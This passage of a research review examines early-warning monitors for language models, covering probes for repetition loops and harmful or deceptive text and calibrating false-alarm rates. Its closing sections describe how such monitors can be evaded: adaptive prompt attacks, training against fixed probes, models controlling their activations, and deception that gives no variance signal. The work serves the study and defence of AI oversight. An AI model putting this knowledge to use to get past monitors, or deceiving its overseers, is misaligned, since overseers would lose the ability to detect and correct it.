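The frozen probe's median first alarm came 172 tokens before the loop's onset on Apertus and 137 before it on Llama, but 108 after it on Mistral. The comparison with random alarms understates the probes' advantage. Random alarms went off in only about a third of the loops, so they came before the onset in just 6–10% of all loops, while the frozen probes raised an alarm on nearly every loop.

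On Apertus and Llama, the frozen probes also flagged tokens about three times as often in the last 256 tokens before the onset as earlier in the same responses, which suggests that they detected something about the approaching loop. On Mistral, they flagged 3% of those last tokens and 5% of the earlier ones, so there was no sign that they detected the loop approaching. Mistral's loops also began sooner, typically around token 410, compared with about 820 on Apertus and 1,140 on Llama, which left less text for a warning.

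Response length may explain part of the probes' success. On Apertus and Llama, loops usually began after a healthy response would have ended, and the probes flagged more tokens as responses got longer, even in healthy ones. Random alarms don't control for this. A better control would be an alarm that always fires at the same token, chosen to match the probes' false-alarm rate. The study's length rule can't serve as this control because it fires only at the token limit, though it had the highest AUROC of any monitor on Llama and Mistral.

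Adapting the layers more than doubled the share of the last 256 tokens that the probes flagged. But when both versions used the same layer, it hardly increased the share of loops with an early first alarm. Many of the extra flags came long before the onset, in responses where the frozen probe had already raised an alarm.

The frozen probes did much worse on prompts from two sources absent from training, programming contests and medical questions. On Llama and Mistral they still detected nearly every loop, but usually after it had begun. Much of the drop may have occurred because the thresholds were in effect stricter on the new sources, where fewer than 1% of harmless responses raised an alarm. With thresholds set for a 1% false-alarm rate, the frozen probes' first alarm was early for 43%, 18% and 8% of detected loops from the original sources, close to their results on the new ones.

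The adapted probes' averages on new sources are unreliable. The 100% on Apertus comes from only 24 loops, and the result on Mistral, 73%, varied widely between training runs. On Llama, the adapted probe warned before 95% of the detected loops in programming answers but only 2% of those in medical answers.

### Where variance and autocorrelation would fit

The untrained scores in this study measured response length, how much of the text repeated earlier text, and the model's average confidence in its next token. Repetition and confidence rise mainly after a loop has completed its first cycle, so it isn't surprising that they gave little warning. None of the scores was the variance or autocorrelation of activations, so the study shows that probes can outperform these scores, but not that they outperform the ecologists' indicators. De Negri and colleagues released their code, so adding those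 indicators to the comparison would be straightforward.

The probes' results are also a poor guide to how well the indicators would work. A linear probe reads the activation at a single token, but variance depends on the squares of activations over many tokens, so the probe can't calculate it unless the model has already stored a summary of it in the current activation. The frozen probe's failure on Mistral therefore doesn't show whether fluctuations grow before a loop. An adapted probe can use attention to combine information from earlier tokens, so its modest result on Mistral's original prompt sources is mild evidence against a strong signal from growing fluctuations.

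In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) averaged the final-layer activations over each sentence of a looping response and sorted the sentences into 200 clusters. The response began to cycle through the same few clusters before it repeated itself word for word. Autocorrelation could reveal such a cycle, but perhaps not at lag 1. If the sentences rotate through four clusters, each sentence resembles the one four places back more than the one just before it. In two other examples, the entropy of the next-token probabilities dropped abruptly towards zero when the loop began, so there was no gradual decline to track beforehand.

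Duan and colleagues' own early-warning method uses a classifier trained on labels to score each sentence's activations, and raises an alarm when the accumulated evidence passes a threshold. De Negri and colleagues report that it caught 64–76% of loops before repetition started, with lead times of 1,306 to 1,872 tokens, but that it also raised alarms on 24–34% of responses without loops, about five to seven times the 5% false-alarm rate they allowed.

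A method can also combine a simple statistic with a small amount of training. In *When Reasoning Goes Astray*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly each new token attends to the prompt and how similarly it attends to the same words in the prompt and in the response. A classifier with only three inputs sorts the partial response into one of four states, such as useful reflection or persistent looping. One input is the trend in attention to the prompt, which resembles the trend ecologists calculate for variance.

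Zhang and colleagues report abnormal trends before repetition begins, but these are averages over responses, so they don't show how many loops would have triggered an early alarm. The loops also came from prompts designed to cause them, such as questions with a missing premise. One of the three inputs is the length of the response so far, which could contribute to the result for the same reason it complicates De Negri and colleagues' findings.

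### Forecasts from the prompt and the first tokens

A monitor that reads only the prompt can raise an alarm before the model writes anything. In *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, Ashok and May (2025) trained linear probes on a middle-layer activation at the prompt's last token. The probes made a prediction only when their confidence was above a threshold that had given about 90% accuracy on validation data.

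On a mixture of malicious and harmless requests, the probe made predictions for 83% of prompts about whether Llama-3.1-8B would refuse, and over 90% of those predictions were correct. Predicting other failures was harder. When the model had to answer in a fixed data format, the probes made no predictions on one of three sets of questions and were at least 84% accurate on the other two. For low-confidence answers, they made predictions on only about 4% of prompts.

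The probes could not predict whether the model would get a multiple-choice question wrong, and they did worse when responses were longer. These limits are serious because an early warning system would be most useful when a long response goes wrong partway through. The probes also make only one prediction per prompt, which doesn't indicate when a failure would occur.

Oladri, Mohamed and Jawahar (2026), in *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early-Detection*, tested probes slightly later, after the first 50 to 300 tokens of reasoning. They gave a seven-billion-parameter reasoning model 200 problems from a mathematics competition. In 38% of cases, the model was still reasoning at 10,000 tokens. A probe at token 50 predicted this with an AUROC of 0.615, and a probe on the strongest layer at token 150 did about as well, at 0.608.

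They compared the probe with a classifier that used counts of repeated phrases and the mean, maximum, standard deviation and trend of next-token entropy. This comes closer than De Negri and colleagues' study to testing a probe against a measure of fluctuation, although the fluctuations are in output probabilities and the classifier also needed labels. The classifier's AUROC at token 50 was 0.541. The probe did better at eight of nine positions, but with only 200 responses the overall difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.063).

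The probe may also have been detecting little more than problem difficulty. The competition's later problems are generally harder. In an earlier run on the same 200 problems, the model failed to finish 41 of the 59 problems from the last third of the exam, but only 46 of the other 141. Predicting failure for every problem in the last third would have given an AUROC of 0.66, higher than the probe's. The study also doesn't identify an onset, so the thousands of tokens between the prediction and the length limit can't be counted as lead time.

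### Reasoning errors and harmful text

Probes can recognise a wrong answer without showing where the reasoning failed. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) sampled many continuations from points along wrong solutions to maths problems. In some solutions they found a single step after which the model almost never recovered. A probe trained on whether final answers were correct had an AUROC of 0.81, slightly better than the 0.77 to 0.78 of a classifier that used only features of the text. But on the larger of two models, the probe rated 81% of the wrong answers caused by a single step as more likely right than wrong.

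Subhnil and colleagues also trained a probe on the smaller model to find the fatal step. In ten training runs, it never beat a rule that guessed a late step from the solution's length alone. Averaging five of these probes did beat the rule, but only under one of two training settings. Even a probe that used all the information in the activations might do poorly, because the fatal step is defined by what happens afterwards, and the text and activations up to that step need not contain that information.

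In *From Judgment to Interference*, Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) trained a separate model to read a response as it is generated and stop it once a set number of tokens look harmful. The model was nearly as accurate as classifiers that read the whole response, and on average it stopped harmful responses after 18% of their tokens.

That 18% is measured from the start of the response, so it doesn't show whether harm had already begun. The method suggests it usually had. The training data labelled content words in harmful sentences, such as nouns and verbs, as harmful, and the alarm goes off only after the monitor has flagged enough tokens. Harmful words were also spread roughly evenly through the harmful responses in that data. The result is therefore evidence of fast detection rather than early warning, though stopping at 18% can still prevent most of the harm.

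Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, trained a monitor called StreamGuard to forecast harm. For each partial response in the training data, they sampled 16 continuations from four models and scored them with a safety classifier. StreamGuard learned to predict the average score from the text so far. Merrill and Srivastava used similar resampling to locate commitment points, but StreamGuard needs the samples only for training. Each forecast takes less than ten milliseconds.

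On 813 harmful responses, the largest version raised an alarm "on time" in 92.6% of cases. Kavumba and colleagues count an alarm as on time if it comes by the end of the first harmful sentence, because their data doesn't mark the exact token where the harm starts. An alarm halfway through a dangerous instruction counts the same as one raised before it. In 91% of the examples, the first harmful sentence was also the first sentence of the response, which left almost no harmless text in which to warn. StreamGuard sets the right goal, but testing it requires responses that start out harmless and are marked with the exact point where the harm begins.

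### Labels or lead time?

Probes need examples of the failure they are supposed to predict, but these can be easy to get. A program can check whether a response follows a format, and another model can find the start of a loop with some human checking. Reliable examples of strategic deception are scarce, as Smith and colleagues argue. The evidence that probes give early warning is therefore strongest for failures that are easy to label. Merrill and Srivastava's classifiers for deception, by contrast, recognise a commitment only as it forms.

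Variance and autocorrelation would be most valuable for failures without labels, but researchers have not yet shown that they give any lead time, even for loops. Researchers also need to measure them in the right direction, which a probe learns from labelled examples. The sevenfold difference between layers on Apertus suggests that choosing the wrong layer could also make them much less useful. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* recommends methods that use the full dynamics of a system rather than only these two summaries.

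The two approaches could be combined. A probe trained on loops provides a direction w, and its dot product with each token's hidden state h, w · h, gives one number per token. Researchers could calculate the variance and autocorrelation of these numbers in a sliding window, then compare both indicators with the probe's ordinary score at the same false-alarm rate. If the indicators rose first, they would add lead time to a probe that already works.

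This would still rely on labelled loops, so it wouldn't test the claim that the indicators are generic. To test that, researchers would have to choose the layer, direction, window and threshold using loops alone, then apply them unchanged to another failure with a marked onset, such as a summary that turns false partway through. An indicator that passed could be worth using even if it were weaker than a probe on loops, because it might also warn of failures for which nobody has trained a probe.

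## How many false alarms would a deployed monitor raise?

Suppose a chatbot writes 1,000,000 responses, of which 100 are harmful. A monitor warns before 60% of the harmful ones and raises a false alarm on 5% of the rest. It therefore raises 60 true alarms and about 50,000 false ones, so about 99.9% of its alarms are false. Mistaking the 5% for the chance that a given alarm is false is an example of the prosecutor's fallacy.

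The table shows what happens at lower false-alarm rates if the monitor still catches 60 of the 100 harmful responses.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms | True alarms | Time to review every alarm for five minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49,995 | 1 in 834 | 4,171 hours |
| 1% | 9,999 | 1 in 168 | 838 hours |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1 in 18 | 88 hours |
| 0.006% | 60 | 1 in 2 | 10 hours |

Real monitors do worse than the lower rows indicate, because a stricter threshold also makes them miss more failures or catch them later. De Negri and colleagues found this with their loop probes.

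A 5% false alarm rate is reasonable for common failures. If 50 of 1,000 responses contain loops and a probe detects all 50, it also raises about 48 false alarms. For rarer harms, developers aim for a much lower rate. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) set its harm classifiers to refuse only 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations.

A new monitor should also catch more than existing safeguards do at the same false-alarm rate. One such safeguard is the model's own refusal, which counts as a false alarm when the request is harmless. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) made this comparison on 15 models. A monitor reading activations just before the reply caught 44% of harmful prompts, while refusal caught 32%. But the monitor's advantage came largely from detecting the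 model's own decision to refuse, including refusals that the researchers' keyword check had missed.

### Every token is another chance

A monitor that checks every token has thousands of chances to be wrong in one response. If each token has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a false alarm, independently of the others, a harmless 4,000-token response has a chance of

1 − (1 − 0.00001)^4000 = 3.9%.

In De Negri and colleagues' study, randomly flagging even one token in 10,000 raised an alarm on 5% of harmless responses.

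Gao (2026) makes the same point about larger units in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*. If each reply in a harmless conversation has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 40% over 10 replies and 64% over 20. If false alarms aren't independent, the chance over 10 replies could be anywhere from 5% to 50%. To interpret a false-alarm rate, we therefore need to know whether it is per token, per reply or per conversation.

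Activations at neighbouring tokens are similar, so false flags tend to cluster. If the flags in the 4,000-token example came in runs of 20, the same number of flags would fall in about a twentieth as many responses, and only about 0.2% of harmless responses would raise an alarm. Developers can't work out the rate per response from the rate per token alone, so they have to measure it directly.

Using many indicators further increases the chance of a false alarm. Variance and autocorrelation, calculated in three window lengths at each of 32 layers, give 192 scores. If each score raises a false alarm on 5% of harmless responses, and only ten of them are independent, at least 40% of harmless responses will raise one or more false alarms. Lowering each score's false alarm rate to 5% divided by 192 would keep the total below 5%, but this would be far too strict if most of the scores rise and fall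 together.

Choosing the best of the 192 after seeing the results also makes it look more accurate than it is. Suppose all of them are useless and independent, and a researcher tests them on 50 harmful and 50 harmless responses. The best will typically have an AUROC of about 0.66 by chance, but only about 0.5 on new responses.

### Calibrating on whole responses

The usual way to correct for repeated testing is to take a set of harmless responses and record the highest score each one reaches at any token. A threshold that 5% of these maxima exceed should raise a false alarm on about 5% of similar responses, however strongly neighbouring tokens are correlated. To combine several layers or windows, one can put their scores on a common scale and record the maximum over all of them.

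Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, use a method called conformal risk control to correct for the limited size of the calibration set. If a threshold raises k alarms on n harmless responses, the method requires

(k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ permitted false-alarm rate.

With 199 harmless responses and a permitted false alarm rate of 5%, k can be at most 9, because (9 + 1)/(199 + 1) is exactly 5%. The 1 is added to account for the next response. If that response comes from the same source as the others, its maximum is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the ranking.

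This guarantee holds on average over all possible calibration sets, so any particular set could still give a threshold that is too loose. Schirmer and colleagues also describe a stricter version that keeps the rate within the limit for, say, 95% of calibration sets. Under Gao's formula for this version, at most four of the same 199 responses could raise alarms.

The stricter guarantee also sets a minimum sample size. If 5% of harmless responses exceed a threshold, the chance that none of 59 calibration responses does is 0.95^59, or just under 5%. Gao therefore needs at least 59 independent harmless cases to certify a 5% rate. The same formula gives 2,995 cases for a 0.1% rate and about 50,000 for the 0.006% rate in the table. At these minimum sizes, the threshold has to be the highest score in the set, so one harmful response left in by mistake could make the monitor much less sensitive.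 If one response in 10,000 is harmful, 50,000 unchecked responses would contain about five.

Calibration cannot make up for a poor score. Schirmer and colleagues monitored Mistral-7B's solutions to maths problems using two scores, one from a separate model trained to grade each step and the other from Mistral's own token probabilities. When they allowed a false-alarm rate of 30%, the grader caught over 90% of wrong solutions, while the token probabilities caught about half.

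A calibrated false-alarm rate can come close to its target on new runs, as Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) show in *PrefixGuard*. They trained a small network to predict whether an AI agent would fail its task, using text records of the agent's actions and their results but no activations. They calibrated on the maximum score of each successful run, with a target false-alarm rate of 10%. On new runs from four benchmarks, the average false-alarm rates ranged from about 7% to 13%. On one benchmark, the rate exceeded 10% in every training run. All of those training runs used the same calibration set, so one unlucky set could explain the high rates.

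PrefixGuard caught an average of 56% to 93% of failed runs, depending on the benchmark. Versions that warned earlier often caught fewer failures. On TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, a version that predicted failure within three steps caught 96% of failures, with an average of 22% of the run left. A version that predicted failure at any later point caught 88%, with 62% of the run left. Huang and colleagues measured warning time back from the end of the run, so some of these alarms may have come after the agent's decisive mistake.

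Most of PrefixGuard's alarms would be true, but mainly because failure is so common in these benchmarks. On τ²-Bench, which simulates customer service, about a third of runs fail. The version that predicted eventual failure caught 88% of the failures and raised false alarms on 11% of the successful runs, so about four in five alarms would be true. If only one run in 10,000 failed, about one alarm in 1,200 would be true at the same two rates.

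### When calibration fails

Gao tested whether probes could predict when an agent built on Qwen2.5-7B would obey malicious instructions hidden in a tool's output. The agent attempted each case up to ten times, and Gao counted alarms per case. One monitor, which averaged activations over the agent's whole prompt, had an AUROC of 0.922 on individual attempts. But at a threshold calibrated to a 5% false-alarm rate, it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed at least once.

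The two results are compatible because a strict threshold depends only on the few highest-scoring harmless attempts. Allowing several attempts per case raises the threshold further, since each additional harmless attempt is another chance for a high score.

A second monitor used only the activation at the prompt's last token. Gao calibrated it to a 10% false-alarm rate, but it raised false alarms in 14 of 75 test cases (19%). If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, the chance of at least 14 false alarms would have been about 0.2%. The test tasks differed from the calibration tasks, and harmless attempts evidently scored higher on them.

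In a further test, on an agent using a web browser, Gao had too few independent harmless cases for calibration (only 23) to certify even a 10% false-alarm rate, so the monitor had to stay switched off. Its false-alarm rate was therefore zero, which could be mistaken for good performance in a table of results.

Despite these failures, activations can be useful at strict thresholds. When Gao combined them with a text classifier in a test on identifying high-stakes requests, detection rose from 38% to 64% at the threshold meant for 5% false alarms.

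False alarm rates can also differ widely between groups even when the average is correct. One of Gao's text-based monitors raised false alarms in 2.7% of cases overall but 14% of those involving the messaging tool Slack. As harmless responses got longer, De Negri and colleagues' probes flagged more tokens, so a single threshold would raise more false alarms for people who ask for long answers. Setting a separate threshold for each position could help, and Schirmer and colleagues suggest this as future work.

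Deployed systems also keep changing. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) recommends checking whether the scores have shifted and, if they have, suspending the old guarantee until someone recalibrates the monitor.

### Waiting for more evidence

A developer can reduce false alarms by requiring several flagged tokens in a row. This filters out isolated flags on harmless responses, so the developer can lower the threshold without exceeding the permitted false alarm rate. But it also delays the alarm until the run is complete. De Negri and colleagues found that the two effects roughly cancelled out. On Llama, one adapted probe's first alarm came before the loop in 65.5% of detected cases with no such requirement, 65.3% when it needed 16 flags in a row, and 64.1% when it needed 64. On Mistral, however, requiring 64 flags moved another probe's typical alarm from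 44 to 80 tokens after the loop began.

Requiring consecutive flags would reduce false alarms even less if the monitor tracked variance in a sliding window. A single activation vector with an unusually large norm stays in a 100-token window for 100 steps and could raise a flag at every one of them.

The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up evidence without demanding an unbroken run. If x(t) is the score at token t, the running total is

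S(t) = max(0, S(t − 1) + x(t) − k),

and the alarm goes off when S reaches a threshold h. The constant k lies between the average score of harmless text and the average score after a change. In harmless text the total therefore tends to fall back to zero, while after a change it tends to climb.

Suppose, as a favourable case, that the score averages 0 in harmless text and 1 after a change, with a standard deviation of 1 and independent values, and that k is 0.5. After the change, S gains 0.5 per token on average, so it takes about 10 tokens to reach a threshold of 5 and about 20 to reach a threshold of 10. The average time between false alarms grows roughly as exp(h), where h is the threshold, so raising the threshold from 5 to 10 makes false alarms about 150 times rarer.

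Itkin (2026, *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*) tested CUSUM on 2,700 responses in which people had marked the hallucinated words. The detectors used statistics of the text and its token probabilities, not activations. Itkin allowed one false alarm per 100 accurate tokens and measured how many tokens each detector took to raise an alarm after the first hallucinated token. CUSUM with a small recurrent network took 11.5 tokens on average, compared with 31 for a simple linear classifier. About 13 of the 19 tokens saved came from scoring each token better, and four or five came from adding up the scores.

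Those averages count only the hallucinations that the detectors caught, and the CUSUM detector caught 24%. Assigning each missed case the longest possible delay raises the averages to between 56 and 66 tokens. The permitted false-alarm rate was also very high. Responses averaged about 120 tokens, so if false alarms came at random, about 70% of accurate responses of that length would contain at least one.

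CUSUM works less well on scores that change slowly, because it counts the same fluctuation again at every token. The recurrent network's score had a lag-1 autocorrelation of 0.94 in accurate text. Based on Itkin's estimates, halving the false alarms would have required raising h by about 16, whereas 0.7 would be enough for independent scores. Variance in a long sliding window changes even more slowly, so a CUSUM based on it would probably have the same problem.

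CUSUM detects a change only after it happens, so it can warn of harmful text only if the score changes before that text begins. It can also estimate where the change began. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) applies CUSUM to a model's uncertainty at each token of a prompt and estimates that the attack begins where the running total was last zero. In a response, the same method could show how far back to go before writing a new ending.

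### What should an alarm trigger?

The tolerable false-alarm rate depends on what happens after an alarm. In the opening example, a monitor with a 5% false-alarm rate is worth using only if preventing one harmful response is worth more than about 830 times the cost of a false alarm. At a 0.1% rate, that threshold falls to about 17 times, provided the monitor still catches 60% of harmful responses. Gao did not measure the cost of reviewing or blocking responses, so we can't tell from the results whether any of the monitors would be worth using.

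Human review is the most expensive option. If each review costs $5 and preventing a harmful response is worth $500, the tolerable rate is about 0.6%.

A second automatic check costs less. *Constitutional Classifiers++* estimates that a linear probe adds almost no computation to generating a token, so it can run on every response and pass only suspicious ones to a slower classifier. Suppose the second classifier confirms 90% of the true alarms and 1% of the false ones. The 60 true and 50,000 false alarms would then become 54 true and about 500 false, so roughly one in ten would be true. This assumes that the two classifiers make unrelated mistakes, but a harmless request written in the style of a jailbreak might trigger false alarms from both.

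Pausing an agent makes most sense just before it does something hard to undo, such as sending a payment. A false alarm then causes a short delay, and the alarm only has to come before the payment, even if the agent committed to it much earlier.

Resampling, or discarding the response and generating another, needs no reviewer and adds at most about 5% to the computation if 5% of responses raise an alarm. It works best when the bad response was a matter of chance. If a prompt leads to deception 95% of the time, the replacement will almost certainly be deceptive too. Resampling also carries a small risk of replacing a harmless response with a harmful one. If every prompt had a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful response, replacing 50,000 harmless responses would produce about five harmful ones, and the monitor would miss two of them.

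Even accurate alarms can make things worse if the response to them is poor. Gao cites a study of AI agents in which a monitor predicted failures with an AUROC of 0.94, yet acting on its predictions could lower the agents' success rate.

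## Could an attacker or the model itself suppress the signal?

The false-alarm rates above assume that nobody is trying to defeat the monitor. In deployment, users might write prompts that produce harmful text without raising an alarm. Training might reward a model for avoiding alarms, whether or not the developer intended this. A model might also deliberately control its own activations.

Researchers have tested whether users, training or the model itself can suppress the signal that probes detect. No published study appears to have tested this for variance, autocorrelation or flickering, so for those indicators we can only reason from theory and from the results on probes.

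### Must a failure produce the signal?

An indicator protects people only if the failure always produces it. Slowing down accompanies a gradual loss of stability, so a shift caused by one unlucky random draw may leave nothing to measure. In that case, an attacker has no signal to suppress. Any prompt that makes the model fail abruptly will get past the monitor, even if the attacker doesn't know the monitor exists.

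A gradual loss of stability is harder to hide. Halving the recovery rate k doubles the variance, so keeping the variance constant would require reducing the noise strength by 29%, and the autocorrelation would still rise. Much of the noise in a language model comes from sampling, so an operator who relies on variance should keep the temperature fixed.

A model can probably deceive without any rise in variance. If it is committed before it starts writing, it can deceive throughout the response without changing basin. Strategic deception does seem to require the model to represent something about what the listener believes. A probe might be able to read that representation, but there is no obvious reason for it to fluctuate more as the lie approaches. If variance does rise before some lies, the cause might be competition between two possible answers. The same competition could precede an honest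 answer, and a model with a settled preference for lying would not show this competition.

Researchers could test whether deception depends on the fluctuations by damping them while a model writes, for example by pulling each activation towards its recent average. If the model deceived just as often, the fluctuations would be a by-product, and training could remove them without removing the deception. If the model deceived less often, researchers would have to check that the damping hadn't simply damaged the model.

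### Users who craft inputs

Determined attackers can evade activation monitors, but some designs make this much harder. *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition* (Liu, He and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) describes a detector that reads the activations at a prompt's last token in several layers. The paper reports that the detector kept over 94% accuracy under adversarial attacks, while the accuracy of other methods fell by 32%. Disguising harmful prompts reduced the models' refusals by 41% but the performance of middle-layer probes by only 6%. So activations can still carry signs of a harmful request even when the model complies with it.

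The detector did worse against an attacker who knew its layers, parameters and thresholds. A one-layer version failed every time, and the full version failed in up to 58% of cases. The 94% figure therefore can't apply to such an attacker.

In a stricter test, the attacker also had to keep the activations close to those of the original prompt, which the model had refused. This attack consistently failed. Liu and colleagues argue that a model can't produce harmful text without moving away from its refusal state, which would give defenders a signal that always accompanies harmful text. The result is weak evidence for this, because the attack they describe was optimised only to lower the detector's score and to stay close to the original prompt. The detector is trained to flag prompts like the original, so those two goals conflict whether or not the model writes anything harmful.

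*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. This work informed the probes Google now uses in Gemini. The selected probe missed 9% of short attack prompts, but 42% of prompts that another model had rewritten to disguise the request. Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a text classifier, also missed 9% of the short prompts but only 21% of the disguised ones. The paper states that its techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the defence.

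Both studies monitored prompts for harmful requests, so they don't show how well a monitor would detect deception during a response. *Latent Undertow* (2026) finds that even an accidental typo in a prompt sharply rotates the activation at the affected token, though the effect fades quickly over the following tokens. In a sliding window, each typo could look like a burst of variance. A monitor that starts with the response should be less affected, because the disturbance has had time to fade.

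### Training that rewards a quiet monitor

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tests what happens when developers train a model to lower a probe's score. When the probe stayed fixed, training reduced the probe's penalty to zero, but the models' average harmfulness remained above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. Training had moved the models' activations to the harmless side of the probe's boundary without removing the harmful behaviour.

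Updating the probe throughout training worked much better. Harmfulness fell, although many answers were garbled. In a separate experiment, a model's honesty score on a test of lying under pressure rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the type of probe, and its answers stayed coherent. New probes trained afterwards detected harmfulness with AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.90 and dishonesty with 0.98 to 0.99, close to the values before training.

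Variance is more like the fixed probe, because its formula never changes. We would need labelled examples to adjust the layer or direction in which we measure it so that it kept tracking deception. Training that rewarded low variance might therefore produce a model that has low variance but still deceives. This is conjecture, but the results with fixed probes make it plausible.

A monitor can also fail when nobody has trained against it. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) trained probes on two models, then tested them after routine updates to the models. After fine-tuning, the AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 43–54% of tests, depending on the method. After quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory, it fell that much in 1–3% of tests. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), the performance of probes matched to a model fell to nearly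 chance within 1,500 further training steps.

In most of these cases the information had moved but was still there. In a follow-up test, Duan repaired all 111 degraded probes by realigning the activations, which required no labels. But *Train the Model, Not the Reader* also describes a training objective that destroyed the information, so even new probes lost accuracy. That objective was meant to make activations easier to explain by pulling them towards reconstructions of themselves.

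Drift like this would also affect variance. If an update rotated the critical direction 60 degrees away from the monitored one, the monitor would pick up only a quarter of the rise in variance, because cos²60° is 0.25. The operator might not notice, since a failed monitor can give the same readings as a working monitor on a well-behaved model.

### Models that control their own activations

Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models*, asked 25 models to copy a neutral sentence while thinking, or not thinking, about a concept such as bread. They tested probes on nine of them at a 1% false-alarm rate. For most of the nine, the probes detected nearly every trial in which the model was told to think about the concept, but only 5–21% of trials in which it was told not to.

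A model can copy a sentence without thinking about bread, so the low figure that Kowalski and colleagues treat as evasion could mean there was nothing to detect. In most models, the concept fell to about its level in prompts that never mentioned it, and rarely much lower. To defeat a deception monitor, a model might have to hide information while using it, which this task doesn't test.

The models' control was also coarse. None could confine a concept to a chosen layer, and their timing within the sentence was imprecise. Keeping variance flat would require much finer control, because a model would have to offset fluctuations from one token to the next. However, these models had not been specifically trained to control their activations, and Kowalski and colleagues expect that such training could improve their control.

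*Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) reports that models given feedback could shift some of their activations towards a target. Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026) object in *In-Context Neurofeedback* that a model can do this just by writing a different sentence, with no access to its own activations. They made four models repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns and showed them a score after each turn. The models showed no reliable control. In one set of results, the measured quantity rose even when the scores were random.

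In *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs*, Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues (2026) extended the test to ten models and 42 measures of their activations. They compared sessions in which the model tried to raise its score with sessions in which it tried to lower it, using the same sentence in both. After 30 turns, the scores differed by 1.8, 1.1 and 0.4 points on a 100-point scale for three models, and by close to zero for the other seven.

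They then tested eight models on sentences that a safety monitor had flagged, such as deceptive answers. No model learned to lower the monitor's score, and one learned to raise it slightly. The scores drifted by tens of points over a session even when the feedback was random, so repeating a sentence in a growing conversation changed the scores far more than any deliberate control did.

Twelve of the 42 measures describe how activations move from token to token, so this is the closest existing test to one on variance or autocorrelation. One of them is the average angle between successive steps. If every direction follows the simple recovery model with lag-1 autocorrelation r, the cosine of that angle is about −(1 − r)/2. As r rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the angle falls from about 104 to 93 degrees. A model that could control this angle might disguise a rise in autocorrelation. But the gaps above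 are averages over all 42 measures, and the sentences were only 10 to 20 words long, too short to contain a trend. The largest model tested had 32 billion parameters, and Baldelli and colleagues caution that more capable models might have more control.

### Possible defences

One defence is to keep the monitor out of training. Kowalski and colleagues recommend this because they worry that training against a monitor hides the problem instead of removing it. However, developers who do this give up a useful training signal. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* used such a signal to improve honesty, and argues that developers can use probes in training and still detect the behaviour afterwards. But the paper tested its new probes on examples like those used to train them, and its attacks weren't designed to defeat the method.

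Keeping the monitor out of training doesn't guarantee that it will keep working. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) trained a small model to prefer the less toxic of its own responses. Probes that played no part in training ended with an AUROC of 0.94 when another probe chose the less toxic response, but 0.87 when a text classifier chose it, even though no probe had influenced that training. New probes trained afterwards reached 0.93 and 0.77, respectively. These numbers come from a single training run and concern toxicity, which is much easier to label than deception.

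A developer could also undermine a held-out monitor without training on it. Choosing whichever of ten versions of a model triggers the monitor least would favour versions in which the monitor misses problems, as well as versions that behave better.

Combining layers has had the most demanding test, because Liu and colleagues gave their attacker full knowledge of the detector. The detector lowered the attacker's success rate from 100% to at most 58% and added about 50 milliseconds per prompt. Combining different kinds of signal can also help. Kramár and colleagues passed a prompt to a language model only when their probe was uncertain, about 8% of the time. The combination made fewer errors than the probe or the language model alone, but the margins of error were wide, and it did not solve the problem of adaptive attacks.

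Adding autocorrelation to variance would give less protection than these combinations, because both measures depend on the same recovery rate and would miss a shift that occurs without slowing down. A probe or a text classifier would be a better addition because it could detect deception that is steady from the start.

Resampling measures how often the response turns deceptive, so it doesn't depend on whether variance is necessary. The model can't behave well only in the test, because the text so far is identical in the test and in the real response. But the operator still needs a way to recognise deception in the continuations, and generating 50 of them takes about 50 times as much compute as finishing the response once. If each continuation has a 1% chance of being deceptive, a sample of 50 will contain no deception about 61% of the time. For an agent, the operator would also have to simulate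 the results of its actions, and the model might detect the simulation.

Disturbing the activations and timing their recovery would measure k directly, so reducing the usual noise could no longer hide a loss of stability. Each measurement requires at least one extra copy of the continuation. The model might also detect the disturbance, since Baldelli and colleagues cite work in which models recognised noise added to their activations. Neither resampling nor timed recovery appears to have been tested against an adversary that adapts to it. Even without an adversary, timing recovery may not distinguish deception from honesty, because a model settled on either might recover equally quickly.
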